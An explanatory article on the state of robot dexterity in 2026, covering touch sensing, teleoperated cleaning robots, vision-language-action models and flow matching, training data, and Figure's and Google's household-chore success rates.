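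Figure, whose plans Brooks criticised, has also added touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes fingertip sensors that can detect three grams, enough to feel a paperclip, and palm cameras for when the hands block the view from the robot's head. In the company's videos, the robot unscrews a bottle cap, takes one pill from an organiser, pushes exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe and picks small metal parts out of a cluttered box. Figure gives no success rates for these tasks. It introduced the touch sensors and palm cameras together, so the videos can't show how much each contributed.

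Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded at Holson's challenges without force sensors, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that robots need touch to be useful. Holson had already explained why some household jobs are possible this way. Folding a towel requires only a pinch, the person folding can see whether they are holding the cloth, and an error of a centimetre or more does little harm. But the robot also managed a keyhole, which leaves much less room for error.

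But the same robot succeeded in only about half its attempts, and touch could well raise that rate. A robot without touch may not detect that it has dropped a sock until its camera shows the sock on the floor. Touch therefore seems to make housework more reliable, though most of it may not require touch. It seems to help more in jobs like using tongs, where cameras reveal little about the forces involved.

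### What robot hands offer in 2026

Robot hands now have as many joints as human hands. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a report on the hands shown at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, puts the human hand at 20 to 22 functional degrees of freedom. The Linker Hand O30 has 20, and the DexHand021 Pro, a combined wrist and hand, has 22. MoonSpring Biomimetics makes a hand with 38, and in the same month Future Human Intelligence announced one with 42 independent movements. Each extra joint gives the software another movement to control. If operators can do little more than open and close the existing fingers, adding joints may not help.

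Strength is no longer an obvious problem either. Linker rates its 740-gram O30 for loads of 30 kilograms. The Pantheon Hand 20 can grip with 500 newtons, roughly as hard as a healthy young man. It weighs 290 grams, though that presumably excludes the motors, which are separate from the hand. These are manufacturers' figures, and they don't show how long either hand can sustain such forces.

Robots may already react faster than people. Figure's software uses readings from the fingertips and cameras to calculate new positions for the robot's joints every 5 milliseconds. In a person, a touch signal travelling at 50 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds to cover a metre of nerve. A robot that takes a long time over a chore may be moving cautiously or retrying the same grasp, as the woman with the matches did. Slow signals are unlikely to be the reason.

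Robot hands compare well with human hands in sensitivity, but they sense touch over less of their surface. Gasgoo lists a hand called the XHAND 1 PRO that can detect 0.01 newtons, about the weight of a gram, but has only 18 touch sensors. Unitree's Dex5-1 has 94. The OmniHand 3 Ultra-M has camera-based sensors in its five fingertips and more than 300 sensing points on its palm. Comparing these counts with a human hand's 17,000 nerve fibres exaggerates the difference, because a camera behind a gel fingertip counts as one sensor but captures a whole image. Still, a person can feel a sleeve brush the side of a finger or the back of the hand, where few robots have sensors.

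Durability is a more serious weakness of robot hands. Schunk, a German manufacturer, sells over 1,000 varieties of two-fingered gripper, but Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. In October 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers had still not proved that multi-fingered hands could do industrial tasks reliably and at a competitive cost. Apart from any difference in skill, human hands have the advantage of healing minor injuries such as blisters by themselves, whereas somebody has to replace a robot's torn gel fingertip.

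Wang also reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is pushing down the price of these hands. According to Merritt (2026), the company 1X is taking orders for its humanoid, Neo, at $20,000. Unless 1X is selling it at a loss, the pair of hands must cost less than that, and probably much less, because the price also covers the rest of the robot. So the price of hands alone doesn't explain why robots aren't already doing most of the cleaning, though a cheap hand that wears out quickly could still be expensive to run.

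### Putting a person in control

Good joints and strong motors don't guarantee that a robot hand can do a chore. Teleoperation is a more direct test. If a skilled operator can make the robot do the chore, the robot lacks only control. This is true even if the operator needs an hour, though a robot that slow wouldn't be worth buying for the chore.

Teleoperation also tests Brooks's argument. If an operator who can see through the robot's cameras but can't feel what its fingers touch completes a chore, that chore doesn't strictly require touch, at least for someone with a lifetime's experience of objects.

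Failures are harder to interpret because the hand may not be the cause. Scholastic describes a Neo robot that struggles with a refrigerator door when the Wi-Fi flickers, a connection fault that a better hand would not fix. Neo may also drop a cup while a technician is controlling the robot. The cause could be weak or slippery fingers, a delay, a poor camera angle, or the technician's inability to feel the cup start to slide.

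Since late July 2026, the San Francisco company Tau Robotics has been running something close to this test in people's homes. It sends out humanoid robots to clean, initially for $30 an hour, and people control them remotely. The robots are about four and a half feet (1.4 metres) tall and have 3D-printed claws for hands, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Each costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. The operators wear virtual-reality goggles and see through the robot's cameras, but neither account mentions any way for them to feel what the claws are holding.

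*Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) lists the service's chores as vacuuming, scrubbing toilets, wiping surfaces, taking out rubbish, and moving chairs and small tables to clean around them. The robots can also make beds and fold laundry, but for these jobs a human pilot performs the motions while sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. If the robots do these chores even fairly well in customers' homes, a claw with no sense of touch is good enough for much of an ordinary cleaning visit. In that case, robots' limited independence is due less to their hands and more to how they are controlled.

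PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's robots don't climb ladders, work outdoors, clean up biohazards or handle medication or cash. This list gives little information about the limits of robot hands. A claw can pick up a banknote, so at least some of the exclusions are probably about safety and liability.

On the first visit in MIT Technology Review's test, according to Newsroom America's summary, the robot had trouble with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. If she is right, the robot's own limits explain only part of the visit's failure.

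The second visit went better, but the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping. A person closing a tap feels the resistance rise and gives it a last firm turn. Tau's operator may have been unable to feel that resistance, the claw may have been too weak to make the turn, or the operator may not have noticed the drip. Tau could find out by showing the operator how much force is on the claw. If the taps then stopped dripping, the claw was strong enough and the problem was that the operator lacked this information.

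Measured speeds would help to separate these causes. Min reports Tau's admission that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner, but gives no times, and Newsroom America describes them only as thorough but slow. An experiment could time one operator cleaning the same kitchen with bare hands, then in gloves thick enough to block most touch, and finally through the robot. The difference between the bare and gloved times would roughly measure how much time the loss of touch adds, and any further time with the robot would come from its body and the connection. If numb fingertips slowed everyone as much as they slowed the woman with the match, lack of touch alone could explain why a robot took four times as long as a person.

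The robot also seems to need less human control for some of these chores. In August, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that the robot didn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly directed it. By November, Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without human help. Both jobs suit a claw because the robot can hold the handle in one firm grip and see where it has cleaned. Making beds and folding laundry still required a pilot.

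## How do robots learn to handle things they have not met before?

Tau's operators can clean an unfamiliar kitchen because they know what a tap is and which way it turns. Software that replaces them needs the same kind of knowledge, but developers can't show it every tap in San Francisco in advance. Most developers therefore start with a neural network already trained on vast numbers of pictures and texts from the internet, then train it further on examples of movement.

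Google made this approach popular in July 2023 with a model called RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The model received the instruction and a camera image, then output eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Seven set the gripper's target position, its angle and how far to open it. The robot moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task.

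When asked to move a can to Taylor Swift, a robot moved it towards the correct photograph, although she appeared nowhere in the training data recorded on robots. It had learned to recognise her from internet data, and had learned the movement from people who had operated Google's robots. Combining these sources works best when only an object's name or appearance is new. Even a large amount of text about corkscrews contains no example of the wrist movement and force needed to use one.

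### From camera image to movement

RT-2 was the first model that Google called a vision-language-action model (VLA). ByteDance's GR-3 is also a VLA. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a more recent VLA, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026.

Suppose the task is to clean up the kitchen. A planning network or a person first breaks it into smaller instructions, such as opening the fridge door. The VLA receives the instruction, images from up to four cameras, a few earlier frames from each, and the current positions of the robot's joints, but no touch readings.

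The model has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most belong to a ready-made network that relates images to words. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", uses the larger one's results to generate movements.

The model outputs a "chunk" of 50 successive target positions for the joints and gripper. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a scheme in which the robot avoids stopping between chunks by continuing with the old one while the model computes the next. A further method keeps the two chunks consistent so that the arm doesn't jerk.

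Frequent replanning lets the robot adjust if the fridge door sticks or somebody moves a chair. It is less useful when something slips, because fifteen steps take 0.3 seconds, and a falling glass drops 44 centimetres in that time.

The model also controls force only indirectly. It outputs target positions, and a simple conventional controller drives each joint towards its target, pushing harder the further away the joint is. So when a gripper closes on a cup, how hard it grips depends on how far inside the cup the target position lies.

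### Flow matching

Operators often demonstrate the same task differently. If a mug stands in the gripper's way, some will go round it on the left and others on the right. A network trained to minimise its average squared error would aim between the two and hit the mug. Flow matching, a common way to generate movements, avoids this by starting from a random number and gradually turning it into one of the demonstrated actions.

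In training, the computer takes a demonstrated action $a$, draws random noise $e$ from a bell curve centred on zero, and picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1. It then mixes them:

$$x = t\,a + (1-t)\,e.$$

The network receives $x$ and $t$, along with the images and instruction, and must predict $a - e$, the change that leads from the noise to the action. Suppose $a$ is how far sideways the gripper should go, in units of 5 centimetres, and the operator moved it 10 centimetres to the right, so $a = 2$. If $e = -1$ and $t = 0.25$, then $x = 0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$, and the correct prediction is $2 - (-1) = 3$. Training repeats this with many actions, random numbers and values of $t$.

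When the robot is working, there is no demonstrated action to mix in, so the computer starts with only noise at $t = 0$. It runs the network to get a prediction, moves the value a small step in that direction, and repeats until $t = 1$. If every demonstration had been $a = 2$ and the noise was 0.5, a perfect network would predict 1.5 every time. Five steps of 0.2 in $t$ would each add 0.3, taking the value from 0.5 to 2.

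Now suppose that half the operators went right ($a = 2$) and half went left ($a = -2$). Many combinations of action and noise could have produced the same $x$, and the best prediction is the average of $a - e$ over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this average is

$$v(x,t) = \frac{2\tanh\!\left(\dfrac{2xt}{(1-t)^2}\right) - x}{1-t}.$$

Starting again from 0.5, the five steps are:

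| $t$ | $x$ before the step | Prediction | $x$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 3.07 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 3.07 | 2.00 |

At first $x$ is pure noise and contains no information about which way to go, so the prediction averages left and right and the value drifts towards the middle. Later, a value to the right of centre is much more likely to have come from a right-hand demonstration, so the prediction moves it to 2. Starting noise of −0.5 would have ended at −2, and in both cases the gripper avoids hitting the mug.

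A real chunk contains many numbers (700 for 50 time steps of two six-jointed arms with grippers), and the network changes them all together. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used ten update steps to get from noise to a chunk, and Ai and colleagues use five. *π0* prints the target as $e - a$, which must be a slip, because the paper's own update rule would then move away from the demonstrated action. *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) gives it as $a - e$.

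### Examples from robots and simulators

Teleoperation produces examples in the form this training needs, with camera images matched to the robot's movements. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that the movements also suit the robot's body, because the robot itself made them. But the examples are expensive to collect. For RT-2, workers recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, or about 20 a day for each robot. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the teleoperation data companies collect is useful for training.

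The recordings used to train robots usually leave out what a hand would have felt. They also show slow movements, because operators move a multi-fingered hand cautiously to keep control of it and avoid damage, and software that imitates them learns to move slowly too. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by skipping frames in both the video and the record of movements, so that a sequence of the same length covers more of the task.

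Very good demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Black and colleagues therefore trained their model first on about 10,000 hours of varied robot data, then on a smaller set of careful demonstrations.

A robot's own trial and error provides many examples of mistakes and recoveries. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning, which makes a robot more likely to make movements similar to those in attempts that went well. The tasks included making espresso and building cardboard boxes. Ai and colleagues then used recordings from this training, and from tests of earlier models, to train π0.7.

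Training a robot on failures is risky because a network that imitates its examples will imitate the bad ones too. To avoid this, Ai and colleagues label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. They then instruct the working robot to aim for a quality of 5 with no mistakes. Without these labels, or without the recordings of robots' own attempts, the model did worse on all four tasks in the comparison, most clearly in successes per hour.

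Data from trial and error includes the effects of real contact, though a robot without touch or force sensors records those effects only through its cameras and joints. Trial and error also requires robots, time, and people to mark the mistakes. It is a poor way to begin learning a task because a robot that never gets the key into the lock, for example, has no successful attempt to reinforce.

Simulation avoids most of these problems, since a computer can run many virtual robots at once and they can't break anything. Figure trained the controller for its humanoid's balance and movement entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments in parallel. Simulation has been less useful for hands. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) explains that manipulation depends on tiny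 deformations and changes in friction that engineers can't measure or model well. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In Ma and colleagues' training data, simulation accounts for only 77 of about 8,250 hours.

In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg gives the example of pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil soon rotates away from the finger, and how it rotates depends on microscopic contacts underneath it. Goldberg says no model could ever predict exactly how it will move. People cope by putting their fingers around the pencil before closing them, which roboticists call caging, so that it can't escape whichever way it turns.

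Caging partly weakens Goldberg's case against simulation. A robot can learn to surround a pencil if the simulator produces enough different turns, even if it can't predict which way a real pencil will turn. This helps less with a wet glass, which can still slip down between the fingers.

### Recordings of people

Far more people than robots do housework, so companies have started paying people to film themselves. Figure's *Introducing Index*, published in August 2026, describes an app that had already collected over 16 million of these videos. Every 1,000 hours of video include 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. This variety matters more than the number of hours. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 explains in *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* ("Robots start buying data from more people", 2026) that picking up a cup 10,000 times in one room is not the same as picking one up in 10,000 different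 places. Yao Maoqing, who runs a company that supplies such data, told the newspaper that there was already too much footage of clothes-folding, and that his customers now want skills like plumbing, car repair and hairdressing.

A video of a person folding a towel contains no commands for a robot, so engineers have to work them out. Ma and colleagues use recordings from cameras that people wear. Software estimates the position of each hand and the bend of its fingers, then converts these into a path for the robot's arm and angles for its finger joints. The model stores every movement as a list of 94 numbers, with set places for parts such as arm joints, grippers and fingers. Each recording fills only the places that apply to it, and training ignores the rest. This format let them combine 7,831 hours of recordings of people with 346 hours from real robots.

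Converting a person's hand movements into robot movements is easiest when the robot's hand resembles a human one. If the robot has five fingers of about human length, each human finger has a counterpart. For a two-fingered gripper, the conversion has to reduce the whole hand to a single number, how far the gripper opens, so the gripper can't reproduce a movement like rolling a pen from one finger to the next.

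Figure argues for giving robots humanlike joints and a humanlike viewpoint. *Project Go-Big* supports this with a robot that learned, from videos of people alone, to walk through cluttered rooms to places like the fridge. This is a fairly easy case, because the software only had to produce a direction and speed of travel, not work out how hard people were gripping objects.

Other results suggest that a robot need not closely match the bodies in its training data. Physical Intelligence found that when it started a model's training with more varied robot data, the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings became more alike, and it also performed better in new situations. Ai and colleagues also report that π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of long, heavy arms it had never been trained to do laundry with, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with those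 arms. A human shape probably makes it easier for a robot to learn from recordings of people, but varied training data can partly make up for a different shape.

Brooks's objection that recordings leave out touch applies even if the robot's body closely resembles a human's. In November 2026, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human recordings that track head and hand movements throughout. But O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, notes that video of hands also lacks the turning forces at the joints.

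### Predicting the next few images

World-action models learn more from such recordings by predicting what the scene will look like next as well as how the robot should move. The DexTacWAM system, which predicted future touch readings, is one of these models. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) explains that predicting the scene also lets a model learn from videos that come with no record of movements. For example, a video of somebody pulling a blanket off a bed can teach the model what happens to the pillows, even though it doesn't show which commands to send the robot.

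*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a model that generates future video frames and movements together by flow matching. As the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so small prediction errors don't build up. Ma and colleagues use prediction mainly for training. Their network learns to predict future images, but the part that generates movements never has access to those images.

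π0.7 borrows the idea in another form. A separate image-generating network draws what the cameras should show once the current step is done, such as a gripper on the fridge handle. The VLA then has to find the movements that lead from the present image to that one. The picture settles details that the instruction leaves open, like how to grasp the handle, and the network that draws it has learned from a much wider range of images than any robot has recorded.

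Adding prediction does not automatically help. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports that carelessly adding movements to a video model can badly damage its ability to handle new situations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in their survey, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, that a predicted future can look plausible and still get the contacts wrong. For example, a mug in a generated video may rise with a hand that isn't quite gripping it. Since these models learn mostly from images, they are likely to be least reliable about the contact information that the recordings leave out.

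### The 100,000-year data gap

Roboticists have argued at conferences for years over whether more data will be enough. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate on the question between six leading researchers in May 2025. In an editorial that August, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that go into a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot data amounted to about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

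Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and he asks how to get there sooner. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he rejects internet video as a shortcut because recovering exact finger movements from flat images is too difficult.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they can handle a wide range of tasks. He says a company should start with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly don't. It should combine learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning methods from geometry and physics that engineers can test and repair one part at a time. This makes the robot reliable enough to sell, and its work then generates data for learning related skills. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels, and its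 machines moved on from sorting parcels to stacking them. People step in when a machine drops a parcel, which happens a few times an hour.

The gap looks smaller if recordings of people count. In August, users of Figure's app were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or about 1,800 years of video a year. At that rate, Figure would reach 100,000 years of video in 56 years. It aims to collect 100 times as much, which would cut the time to about seven months. These totals include poor, fraudulent and repetitive videos that Figure later removes. They also count video of people, whereas Goldberg counted video together with a robot's commands.

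Figure tested whether recordings of people help robots handle objects. It compared two models with the same design and the same training for three chores, but only one had first learned from the recordings. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and tested its robots on housework in each"), an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, the recordings raised the success rate in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. This is strong evidence that robots can learn something useful from them. But the other model had no earlier training at all, so the test doesn't show that recordings of people are better than the internet pictures and text that most VLAs start from. Both models also needed training data for each chore.

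Nobody knows whether robots need the 100,000 years of data that language models had. A robot that starts from one of those models already benefits from that data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives some reason to expect that more data will keep helping. Its models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving with more training on physical interaction, while those with 1 billion stalled. The company measured how well the models predicted the next movement in a task they had not trained on, which is easier to improve than actual success at the task.

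Goldberg's case for conventional engineering is stronger than his arithmetic, at least for now. Even π0.7 relies on some conventional engineering. When the model specifies where the gripper should go, a standard geometrical calculation converts this into joint angles. But learned systems are replacing some of this engineering. The controller that Figure trained in simulation replaced 109,504 lines of code its engineers had written by hand.

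Data from working robots and recordings of people have different gaps. Ambi's machines record their own commands and what happened to each parcel, but even 100 million parcels provide very little data on handling things like shirt sleeves. Figure's contributors record people handling sleeves, jars and cat litter in thousands of homes, but not how hard they press. A robot working in homes could fill both gaps if it had touch sensors and was useful enough for people to let it in.

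## How well do robots do chores in homes they have never seen?

In September 2026, Figure published the results of testing its humanoid robot in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robot had never entered. The company had it tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. The robot completed the whole chore in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure's founder posted roughly four hours of video from the homes when he announced the results (Adcock, 2026).

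Park (2026) gives the fullest account of the rules in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* ("Helix 2.5, a humanoid model that did housework in 30 homes it had never seen"). To pass, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket when tidying, fold four towels and put them in a basket when doing laundry, and place two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the top of the bed and spread the duvet flat when making the bed. Figure gave no credit for part of a chore, and if a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure. The robot had one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

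Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, put down the towels without controlling how they lay, and messed up the bed. Figure ran the same trials with a second version of the software that had not first learned from recordings of people.

| Chore | With recordings of people | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
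| Tidying 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All trials | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last rate as 9%, but as Park points out, the counts on its chart come to 8%.

Figure describes these results as zero-shot, meaning that the homes and objects were new to the robot. But Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each of the three chores in other places. It kept each version unchanged across all 30 homes. The results therefore don't show whether the robot could have done other chores in those homes, such as cleaning a mirror or emptying a bin.

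Figure also supplied the toys, towels and bedding that made up the mess, so only the furniture belonged to the homes. It set these items aside in advance, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 notes in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends its robot into strangers' homes unprepared for the first time") that rented homes may lack hazards such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa. A reporter for another Chinese outlet thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) ("Figure AI claims to have found a scaling law for robots, but rivals say it can't generalise at all").

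Adcock stressed that the robot had succeeded in every one of the 30 homes. This is a weak test, because there were 14 trials per home on average, and a robot with a 56% chance of success in each trial would fail all 14 in only about one home in 100,000. The success rate for each home would be more informative, because an average of 56% could mean that the robot does about equally well everywhere, or that it succeeds nine times in ten in some homes and hardly ever in others.

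The robot's speed varied with the chore. In the videos described by 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) ("Figure's new model does chores in 30 unfamiliar homes"), it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, an average of more than 75 seconds each. Most adults could fold a towel in a quarter of that time. Tidying a room took only about a minute and a half, though a person handed the robot the basket. Figure chose which videos to publish, so they may not show the robot's typical speed.

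### Is the unfamiliar home to blame?

Two people from rival robotics companies criticised Figure's results almost at once. Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoids, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but thought the rates proved that robots trained by imitation can't generalise. According to 极客公园, he counts a system as generalising only if it works every time in a new place.

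That definition combines two failings: being unreliable at a chore anywhere, and doing it worse in an unfamiliar home. If the robot made 56% of beds properly both in strangers' homes and in Figure's own laboratory, it would be an unreliable bed-maker, but the unfamiliar homes would not have made it worse. We therefore need to know how well the robot does in familiar surroundings to measure the effect of new ones.

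Figure compared Helix 2.5 with an earlier model, Helix 02, which was trained with data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 achieved about the same success rate in homes it had no data from, with half as much training data for the chore. If familiarity with the place were enough to make a robot reliable, Helix 02 should have done much better. But the models also differ in other ways. Helix 02 started from a network that already related images to words, whereas Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on its recordings of people.

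A cleaner experiment would be to collect training data in ten of the 30 homes, retrain Helix 2.5 on that data, and repeat the trials there. If success rose to 95%, most of the failures would be due to variation between homes. If it stayed near 56%, the cause would more likely be a problem that occurs in any home, such as poor touch sensing or balance.

The recordings raised the success rate nearly sevenfold in homes the robot had never entered, which is also hard to reconcile with Ensslen's conclusion.

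Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, made a more modest criticism. He wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 trials that failed. Sunday had reported that its own system, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments without help, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns that this rate is not directly comparable with Figure's 62%, because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. At 99.1% per garment, a robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, which is still far above Figure's rate. This conversion doesn't account for differences between garments and towels, or between the places where the robots worked. But Sunday's result, along with that of Gobano's towel folder, suggests that robots can fold cloth without failing in a large share of attempts.

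### Would more recordings raise the rate?

Figure argues that its robot will improve as the company collects more recordings of people. To test this, it trained four models of the same size, each on twice as many recordings as the last, then gave them all the same training for the chores. With each doubling, the models got better at predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the results from the three smaller sets to forecast the error for the largest, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error.

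That accuracy is impressive, but the forecast covers only three doublings and concerns prediction error. As with Generalist AI's results, a lower error may not mean more successful trials. Most moments in a chore, such as an arm swinging towards a pillow, are easy to predict. A model can improve at these and still misjudge the moment when the robot's fingers close on the edge of a duvet. That moment has little effect on the average error but decides whether the trial succeeds. 华尔街见闻 adds that Figure varied only the amount of data, so the trend doesn't show that bigger models would do better.

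The recordings were not specially chosen to help with the test, and according to 爱范儿, none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of them. By September, though, people were uploading about 35 minutes of video every second, or 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's uploads would be about 960 hours. Figure discards some of this as poor or repetitive. By comparison, ByteDance had only 116 hours of recordings when it trained GR-3 to put clothes on hangers. Robots may improve much less at chores that people rarely film than at making beds.

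Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power and may commit more than $6 billion. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that the first of the new hardware will arrive in the second half of 2027. Before then, Figure could spend much less to learn how many more chores its robots finish with each doubling of the training recordings, by running its 420 trials with the models trained on one, two and four units of recordings.

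### Google's humanoid and its hands

Google DeepMind has published success rates for a wider range of actions. Its Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), controls a humanoid's legs, torso, arms and fingers together. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which a person told Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, went over to the shelves, bent down and put it away.

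The success rates are lower than the demonstration suggests. A robot using Gemini Robotics 2 picked up an object from the floor in 45.7% of attempts and tied a bin bag in 44%, according to Lellouche (2026), in *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde* ("Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2, an AI for humanoid robots"). Picking something up from the floor doesn't require especially nimble fingers, but a humanoid has to crouch without falling over and reach past its knees. A robot with arms on a low wheeled base could avoid that.

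Figure's robot seems to have done much better at picking things up from the floor, since it had to collect every toy to complete a tidying trial. But Figure had trained one version of its model for that chore alone, and the robot had up to a minute per toy, long enough to try again after a miss. The two companies' tests differ too much to show which robot is better.

In Google's tests, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers succeeded in 89.6% of attempts at precise insertion, while a human-like hand sealed a ziplock bag in only 40%. These two rates can't establish whether the extra fingers helped or hurt, because the tasks were different and sealing a floppy plastic bag might be just as hard for the gripper. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's analysis of Google's chart, compares the rates and concludes that more degrees of freedom produced worse results in fine work.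 Google's caption supports a weaker claim, that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging" while the gripper tasks and whole-body tasks go better.

Google announced a successor in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as more dexterous, more reliable and safer than earlier models, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that Google designed it to learn faster. It came less than four months after its predecessor, so success rates from July may already understate what Google's robots can do.

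### New arms and harder chores

A robot may have to work with unfamiliar objects or arms as well as in unfamiliar homes. When Physical Intelligence released its model π0.5 in April 2025, it argued that doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects was the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of feats of agility and dexterity. A year later, Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 could follow instructions in unfamiliar places, including for multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. When they gave it unfamiliar arms, it folded T-shirts about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts.

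The operators and the software used the same arms, so the comparison isolates control better than most. Neither had practised folding shirts with that robot, though the operators had handled shirts all their lives. If π0.7 could match them, better software might not have helped much with that job, and the remaining difference between the robot and somebody folding a shirt by hand would come mainly from the arms, the grippers and the lack of touch. However, the operators would probably have improved with practice, so the result shows only that the software matched an expert's first attempts.

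Holson's household challenges, which Physical Intelligence attempted in December 2025, tested a wider range of skills. Besides using the key and the spray bottle, the robot made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy frying pan. Physical Intelligence trained its model further on each chore before testing it.

The robot's average success rate of 52% is close to Figure's 56%, but the tests were difficult in different ways. Physical Intelligence chose fiddly chores but did not test them in 30 homes. Figure chose three fairly simple chores and varied the homes and objects. Neither result shows how well a robot would handle both kinds of difficulty at once, as a household would need it to when washing a greasy pan in a sink it had never seen. Its success rate would probably be lower than in either test.

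爱范儿 suggests that trials with ordinary families would become more attractive if a robot could do 10 to 12 kinds of chores and succeed 80% to 90% of the time. Figure would have to add seven to nine kinds of chores and cut its failure rate by more than half to reach that level.

### Twenty steps in a row

Most chores consist of many steps, and a robot can do each one fairly reliably and still fail at the whole. If a chore has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and any failure spoils the chore, then the probability of finishing it is

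$$p^n.$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 97% of the time would finish a 20-step chore 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it would finish 98% of the time. A 97% robot drops or misplaces something in 3% of its steps, so it might look very good to somebody watching for a minute, but it would finish a 40-step chore only 30% of the time.

In Figure's results, tidying had the lowest success rate of the three chores, but it also involved the most objects. If each of the 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate for the whole room would mean about 94% for each toy. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel and 91% for each pillow or side of the duvet. So the robot may have been better at handling toys than towels or bedding, and failed at tidying more often because there were 14 toys to put away.

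To go from tidying 40% of rooms to 90%, the robot would have to succeed with about 99.25% of toys, reducing its failures from roughly one toy in 16 to one in 130. A small improvement in handling each object can greatly improve the results for a whole room. Going from 94% to 97% per toy would raise the success rate for 14 toys from 42% to 65%.

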